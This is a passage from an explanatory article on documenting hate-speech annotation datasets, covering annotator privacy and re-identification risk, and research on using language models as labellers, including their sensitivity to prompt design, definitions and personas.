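| Annotators | Six, aged 20–45, fluent in English and living in Britain. The team includes Muslims and Christians |
| Experience of abuse | At least two had received abuse about their religion |
| Recruitment and pay | Advertisements at two universities; £16 an hour, including training and breaks |
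| Guidelines | Version 1 for comments 1–2,000 and version 2 for the rest; both attached. The only change: harsh criticism of a religion's teachings no longer counts as hate speech |
| Interface | Screenshot attached. Annotators saw the headline and the comment, but no earlier comments |
| Labels | Three per comment, under random identifiers; Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |
| Disagreements | Majority vote, no discussion |
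| Result | 300 hateful comments among the first 2,000 and 540 among the other 6,000 |
| Known gaps | The builders didn't relabel the first 2,000 comments. No annotator was Sikh or Hindu |

Suppose a charity wants to train a filter that removes hate speech but keeps criticism of religion. If it had only the labels, it would train on all 8,000 comments, and the filter would learn from the first 2,000 to treat some criticism as hateful. An employee who spotted the contradictions would probably blame careless annotators. From the record, the charity can see that the rule changed and only became narrower. Any comment that wasn't hateful under version 1 isn't hateful under version 2 either, so the charity needs to relabel only the 300 hateful comments from the first batch. With three annotators per comment, that takes 900 labels, compared with 6,000 for the whole batch.

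A researcher who prefers the broader rule would have to recheck the second batch instead. Its 540 hateful comments would still count, but the other 5,460 could include criticism that would have been labeled hateful under version 1. Using only the first 2,000 comments may be less work.

### How a few facts can identify an annotator

The record omits which annotators are Muslim and which received abuse. With only six people, colleagues could easily identify them.

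Suppose a team hires 12 annotators from a university department with 300 students. It publishes a row for each person with their gender, year of study, first language, religion, sexuality and experience of abuse. One row describes a woman in her final year whose first language is Turkish. If half the students are women, a third are in their final year and one in 25 grew up speaking Turkish, and these traits are unrelated, the expected number of matches is

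300 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/25 = 2

If only one of the two worked on the project, her classmates will know which row is hers, and so will learn her religion, her sexuality and whether she has been abused. If the labels carry the same identifier, her classmates can also look up every post about their own groups that she labeled harmless.

Rare traits make a person easiest to identify. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that removes personal details from texts, gives the example that living in Rhode Island identifies someone more easily than living in California. Combinations of traits matter too, since a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one.

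Some dataset builders publish much of this information. *ToxiREX* had three annotators for each language, and its appendix lists each of them. One table gives their job or degree programme and their experience of abuse. Another, with the same identifiers, gives their age, gender, country, first language, politics, religion and sexuality. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) is more cautious, with an age range and broad regions for its five annotators, but it also gives the jobs and genders of the two people who did each task, which may be enough for colleagues to identify them.

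Random identifiers solve only part of the problem. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about faces, replaced annotators' Mechanical Turk identifiers with random ones but published, with their consent, each person's age, nationality, ancestry and gender. The random identifiers break the link to the worker's account but would not have protected the student in the example.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels under random identifiers carries little risk in many cases, because annotators are usually professionals who have agreed to take part. This holds for doctors who label medical scans, but labels for abuse reveal more about the annotator, and the risk rises sharply when annotators' traits are released with them.

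### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | In the example | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | The row says only "woman, student", which fits about 150 people | They can't check whether anyone knew Turkish slang |
| Separate files | One file has the labels, and another has totals for each trait | They can't compare women's labels with men's |
| Controlled access | Researchers apply, and promise not to identify anyone | Time, and access for people without an institution behind them |

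Separate files protect people only if the second one contains totals. A row for each annotator would still identify the student, even with no link to her labels. Totals can also reveal everybody's answer, for example if all three annotators for a language gave the same answer about their religion.

Controlled access keeps the most information, but someone has to run it for years. Vidgen and Derczynski favour a data trust, an institution that would hold many abuse datasets, so that researchers would need approval only once to use them all. They describe how Jihadology, an online archive of extremist material for researchers, built a secure area after British officials tried to shut it down in 2019. They warn that such a solution is expensive.

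Larger pools also help protect annotators' anonymity, but less so for people in small demographic groups. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had 1,481 annotators, yet a few of its demographic groups had four members or fewer, and one had a single member.

Advice to dataset builders conflicts on whether to release individual annotators' demographics. McMillan-Major and Bender tell builders to report demographics only for the whole dataset, and to use ranges when the pool is small. Prabhakaran and colleagues urge them to release annotators' traits along with their labels whenever they can do so responsibly. The right choice depends largely on pool size and recruitment. With a thousand crowd workers spread across a country, it is fairly safe to release a row for each annotator with broad demographic categories, and perspectivists need that data. With three students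 per language, builders should publish only totals. They can still compare their annotators' labels privately and publish any clear pattern, although later users will then have answers only to the questions the team considered.

Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators for permission to publish their details. Consent means less when a lecturer asks their own students. Díaz and colleagues also ask whether annotators can withdraw their data later. To make that possible, dataset builders must keep a private list linking names to identifiers, and that list can leak.

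### Which facts are worth collecting

The safest way to protect annotators' personal information is not to collect it. A table by Xu and Jurgens shows that dataset builders differ greatly in how much they ask annotators about themselves. ArMIS, an Arabic misogyny dataset, reports annotators' gender and religious beliefs. IndoToxic2024, an Indonesian hate speech dataset, reports nine facts about each annotator, including disability, religion, LGBTQ+ identity and presidential vote. Even if each of the nine had only two possible answers, there would be 512 combinations.

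Those who want more information about annotators cite evidence that backgrounds and attitudes can affect labels. For subjective tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting relevant details such as age, gender, country of residence and origin, and political orientation, but they warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data they don't need. Orlikowski and colleagues, whose models did not improve when given annotators' real demographic groups, argue that such information is sometimes irrelevant and may violate people's privacy.

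Less personal questions could be a compromise. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that answers about people's online preferences were very useful for predicting their ratings, and it describes such questions as less invasive than demographic ones. But *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that survey answers can also be used to predict annotators' race and gender far better than chance. A builder who drops the question about race but publishes the survey answers may still reveal it. Questions about attitudes carry a similar risk. In Sap and colleagues' first study, racist beliefs predicted ratings better than race or gender did, but few annotators would want their name attached to a score for racism.

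Which facts about annotators are worth collecting depends on how people will use the dataset. If the labels apply a written policy, users mainly need to know how well annotators understood the posts and the rules, but if the labels record opinions, users need to know whose opinions they are. Builders can test each question they plan to ask annotators by naming a decision that a different answer would change. The charity in the example would hesitate to use a dataset about religious hate if every annotator belonged to the same religion, but their sexuality would not change its decision.

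## Language models as annotators

A language model has no age, religion or experience of abuse to document, and it doesn't need rest or counselling. Dataset builders write their instructions once, as a prompt, and the model uses them to label every post. Supporters of prescriptive annotation hope that a model will apply one written standard consistently to millions of posts, while perspectivists hope that it can answer as many different people would, without the cost of recruiting them.

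Models can label very well when a question has a right answer. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 uses on Reddit. The best model was right 94.5% of the time, and the human majority vote was right 86.2% of the time. People often disagree about whether a post is hateful, so it matters more which answer a model gives and whether it answers consistently.

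### Twelve versions of one task

In an earlier experiment, Christoph Kern and colleagues varied the screen layout for human annotators. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, by a team that included Kern, repeats this kind of experiment with language models. Seven models each labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, three times in each of 12 versions of the task. The versions varied whether a model answered the two questions separately or together, and in which order, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also stated its confidence. All versions used the same definitions.

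| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model and version, repeated | 0.91 |
| Same model, different version | 0.76 |
| Model and the human majority label | 0.54 |

The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and version. A builder who tested a model only by rerunning the same prompt would miss this variation and conclude from the 0.91 that the labels were reliable. Averaged over all versions, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets hateful and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Batches of six raised the share in three models and lowered it in the other four, so no single correction for batching would work for all of them.

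The team then worked out how much each choice adds to the uncertainty of an estimate. The figures are standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Source of variation | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Which 3,000 tweets were in the sample | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Running the same prompt again | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Version of the task | 5.72 | 5.60 |
| Choice of model | 6.93 | 3.25 |
| All four combined | 9.03 | 6.53 |

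The total margin is the square root of the sum of the squared parts. Counting only the first row gives a margin of ±1.7 points on the share of hate speech. Counting all four rows gives ±17.7 points, about the same margin as a random sample of 27 perfectly labelled tweets. More tweets would shrink only the first row. The team calls the variation from the task version and the model "instrument uncertainty".

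People's labels also shift with the layout, but less. Across the five human versions, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language. None of these versions asked for confidence. Across the six model versions that didn't ask for it either, the standard deviation was 5.1 and 4.6 points, or 1.9 and 1.4 times as large. These ratios are rough because the two sets of versions differed and different people labeled each human version.

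The models' totals moved more than people's did, even though the models' labels agreed more between versions (median kappa 0.76) than the human groups agreed with each other. This is probably because the quirks of hundreds of people partly cancel out in the total, while a layout that makes a model slightly stricter does so on all 3,000 tweets. Tests on people don't predict the direction of the models' shift either. Asking both questions together lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6.0 points and raised the models' by 2.7.

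The team also checked whether a model's stated confidence could identify unstable labels. On average, confidence differed by only 5 to 6 points from how often the label survived a change of version, which is better than the team's pessimistic conclusion suggests. It differed by 16 to 22 points from how often an individual human annotator agreed. Confidence is therefore some guide to whether a model will repeat a label, but a much weaker guide to whether people will agree with it. Confidence also varied with layout, falling by 6.6 points for the offensive-language labels when the same tweets came in batches.

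### Does the model use the definition?

The 12 versions shared one definition, so comparing them can't show whether the models followed it or relied on a notion of hate speech from their training. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* by changing only the definition in the prompt. Definition sensitivity is the share of texts whose label changes when one published definition replaces another, averaged over all pairs of definitions. Rewording alone can also change labels, so the researchers paraphrased some definitions without changing the rule. The paraphrase floor is the share of labels that changed as a result.

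Three models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled each text "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". The hate speech texts were 600 comments drawn at random from a public dataset, and the four definitions included those behind the Davidson corpus and Waseem and Hovy's tweets. The table gives the range across the three models:

| Concept | Labels changed by another definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase |
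|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |

In all three models, a new definition of hate speech changed about twice as many labels as a paraphrase did, so the models did respond to the rules. For protest, a new definition changed between four and seven times as many labels as a paraphrase.

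The low figures for hate speech mostly reflect how few comments were hateful, so they are weak evidence that the labels are robust. No model labelled more than 3.3% of comments as hate speech under any definition. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 20 of the 600 comments (3.3%) as hate speech under the broadest definition and 4 (0.7%) under the narrowest. If the 4 were among the 20, only 16 labels (2.7%) would differ, yet the narrowest definition would have removed four fifths of the hate speech. The counts are too small to put much weight on that ratio, but they show why a dataset builder should report the change in the number of hateful posts as well as the share of all labels that changed. Mamaev and colleagues also chose the protest and assassination texts to include borderline cases, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

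The 61% for fake news has a different cause. Claude Sonnet 5 received texts in batches of up to 50 and often gave a whole batch the same label. When the researchers resubmitted one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

Some disagreement between models and people comes from the texts and the instructions. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agree with people most where people agree with one another, and models also tend to disagree with one another on the texts that divide people. Clarifying vague instructions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. Dataset builders could therefore have several models label posts using the draft guidelines, and look at the posts where the models disagree, before paying anyone for a pilot.

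### Estimating what a group thinks

A perspectivist can ask a model what share of women would call a comment toxic, instead of asking for its own verdict. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the strongest case for this. Nobody can observe the share directly, they argue, so a model and a handful of annotators are both estimating it, and the better estimator is the one with the smaller average squared error:

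error of k people's own answers = p × (1 − p) / k

error of a model = bias² + variance

Here p is the real share of the group that would call the comment toxic. A few people's answers give an unbiased estimate of p that varies a lot, while a model's estimates hardly vary but may be consistently too high or too low.

The researchers tested this on 120 comments. At least 50 members of each group had said whether they found each comment toxic, and the researchers treated each group's average as the truth. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Most abuse datasets have no more labels than that, so this accuracy is useful, but matching so few answers is a modest result because they give only a rough idea of what a group thinks. Asking 50 women would cut the typical error to about 7 points or less, whereas asking the same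 model 50 times barely helps because most of its error is bias.

The models did worse on narrow groups and usually on less common ones. On a second dataset, error rose steadily as the researchers added traits to the description of a group. People were also better than most models at guessing which comments men and non-binary people would disagree about. Turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse. Amin and colleagues found that the model then tended to shift from estimating what people would say to judging the comment against a definition, which is useful for enforcing a policy but not for a survey.

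### Asking a model to be someone

A more common method is to give the model a persona, such as a 45-year-old Black woman, and ask for the label that person would choose. To know whether this helps, researchers first need to know whose judgements the model matches without a persona.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, compared GPT-4o and Claude with people who had rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness. On a five-point scale, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators'. The study found no significant gap between men and women, and the researchers stress that the effects are small. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, found a similar pattern in 23 open models, which were closest to white and college-educated annotators.

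They then added a description of the annotator to the prompt. The table shows how far each group's offensiveness ratings really differed from the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the description moved the ratings of models trained to follow instructions:

| Group in the prompt | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
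| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the models rated them as if women were more easily offended. For Black annotators, the description moved the models' ratings in the right direction but too far, so they matched the annotators' own less well than without it. The worst result was for Black women. Models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions improved for nearly every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this training introduces the stereotypes. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and bigger commercial models may behave differently.

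Schäfer and colleagues also gave models irrelevant details about the annotator, such as house number and star sign. These changed the ratings too, sometimes by more than the demographic details did, though in no consistent direction. Dataset builders therefore can't assume that a model has taken on an annotator's perspective just because its labels change with the annotator's description.

These results are consistent with those of Amin and colleagues, who asked for a group's average. Reproducing the full spread of a group's answers is harder, and a perspectivist dataset needs that spread.

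### Correcting models with a few people

Instead of trusting a model's picture of a group, researchers can measure how wrong it is and subtract the error. In its simplest form, the method, called prediction-powered inference, is:

estimate = model's average over all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) over the texts people rated

Suppose a model rates 1,000 comments for offensiveness, and its average rating is 2.0 out of 5. People over 50 rate a random sample of these comments, and their ratings average 0.6 lower than the model's on the same sample. The estimated average rating by people over 50 for all 1,000 comments is then 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4.

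Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, extend this by spending more of the human budget on groups the model gets wrong. After a first random batch of human ratings, a second program learns which annotators' traits go with large errors by the model. People with those traits then have a higher chance of selection, and their ratings count for less, so that the group isn't overrepresented in the result. These are the results for offensiveness, with GPT-5.2 and 200 human ratings, averaged over three age groups:

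| Method | Average error (points) | Error for over-50s | Intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.1 | 27.9 | 12% |
| Model told the annotator's traits | 19.7 | 28.4 | 13% |
| Model corrected, raters chosen at random | 3.9 | 5.6 | 95% |
| Model corrected, more raters where it errs | 6.0 | 5.2 | 95% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the model's labels. Concentrating the raters helped the over-50s slightly but made the average worse, and Mehrotra and colleagues present it as a way to help badly modelled groups rather than a better method overall. Their main comparison shows that model labels need correcting, but it leaves out the result from the 200 human ratings alone, so it doesn't show how much the model labels add to them.

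### Training a classifier on model labels

The best evidence on whether models can replace people in ordinary dataset building comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, whose researchers labelled comments on German parties' TikTok accounts as anti-immigrant or not. They trained the same four classifiers on labels from crowdworkers and from GPT-5.2, then tested them against 1,200 comments labelled by several people each:

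| Training labels | Cost | F1, averaged over both labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.724–0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |

With the larger set of model labels, three of the four classifiers beat the versions trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, worked about as well as the human ones. The human labels were at a disadvantage because only one crowdworker labeled each training comment. Trained annotators might have done better, but would have cost far more.

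Like the human annotators, GPT-5.2 needed two questions, one asking whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and the other whether it portrays them negatively. It labelled 30.2% of the comments anti-immigrant when asked a single question, compared with 21.8% when it answered both. Among comments about welfare, the share was 62% with one question and 34% with two. The single question apparently led the model to treat any complaint that mentioned immigration as hostile.

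Every model and prompt still flagged comments about border control at rates 45 to 63 percentage points higher than people did. Few comments concern this topic, so the problem barely shows in the overall scores, but a platform using such labels would remove legitimate political criticism. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident in their errors. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11–30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. A moderation team that reviewed only low-confidence decisions would catch fewer of these errors.

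### Bangla and other languages with less data

Language models learn from much less text in some languages, and dataset builders in those languages also have the fewest trained annotators. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments, which three graduate students had sorted into five kinds of hateful content and "not hateful". The prompt gave the model an identity, such as "journalist" or "not journalist", which shouldn't have affected the label. Switching the identity produced a 31% mismatch in GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels.

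Qwen 2.5, a small model, gave nearly the same labels whether its assigned identity was "female" or "not female", with a mismatch under 1%, but it performed poorly, with an F1 of only about 0.41 for the "female" identity. Most models also gave reasons that closely resembled the students' even when they chose the wrong label, so a convincing explanation isn't sufficient grounds for accepting a label.

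Hasan and colleagues conclude that no model reached human-like reliability. They required a kappa of at least 0.85 with the human labels, which few human teams reach on hate speech. Labels such as "offensive" and "harmful" also overlap, and scores rose when the researchers removed "offensive". The models are old, and nobody ran the same test in English, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to Bangla. Anyone building a Bangla dataset today should test current models on a sample of local posts before relying on this result or a good score in English. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which assesses models on an English-language hate speech corpus, likewise warns that accuracy on a benchmark may not transfer.

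### What to report

A dataset labelled by a model needs the documentation that any dataset needs, plus:

- the model and its exact version, the date, the temperature setting (which controls randomness) and the full prompt, including the definition;
- whether the model saw posts singly or in batches, the order of the questions and whether it stated its confidence;
- how labels and the number of hateful posts change under at least one other reasonable version of the task, and under several if the builders estimate how common abuse is;
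- how many labels change under a competing definition and under a paraphrase;
- how many posts the model couldn't decide, and what the builders did with them;
- how the labels compare with those of people who labelled a random sample without seeing the model's answers.

The last item takes the most work. Labelling 400 of the posts a model flagged would show its precision to within about five points. Finding the hateful posts it missed is much harder. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, as in Tonneau and colleagues' random tweets, and a model finds 90% of them, only about one in 3,400 of the remaining posts is hateful. Builders can reduce the work by concentrating on posts flagged by another model or by a different version of the same one, as long as they also check some posts that none of them flagged.

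### When are human labels still needed?

For a written policy, researchers could answer this by training two teams of annotators on the same guidelines. Both teams would label posts from before and after the models' training data ends, including many on subjects such as border control. Several models would label the same posts under several versions of the task. If the models agreed with each team as well as the teams agreed with each other, on both old and new posts, builders could stop buying human training labels and pay people to write rules and check samples. If the models did worse only on the newer posts, builders would need fresh human labels whenever slang or targets changed. If they did worse on particular subjects, people should label the posts on those subjects.

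A dataset of opinions needs a different test, because its builders want to measure the people's answers themselves. Researchers would collect several hundred ratings per post from each group and find out how many they need to estimate the group's view to within ten points, with and without a model's estimates to build on. Without a model, they would need up to about 96 ratings per post, the number for an evenly split group. If a corrected model brought that down to 30, a perspectivist could cover three times as many posts with the same number of ratings. The reduction would probably be smallest for small groups, whose views models estimate worst and whose members are the hardest to recruit.
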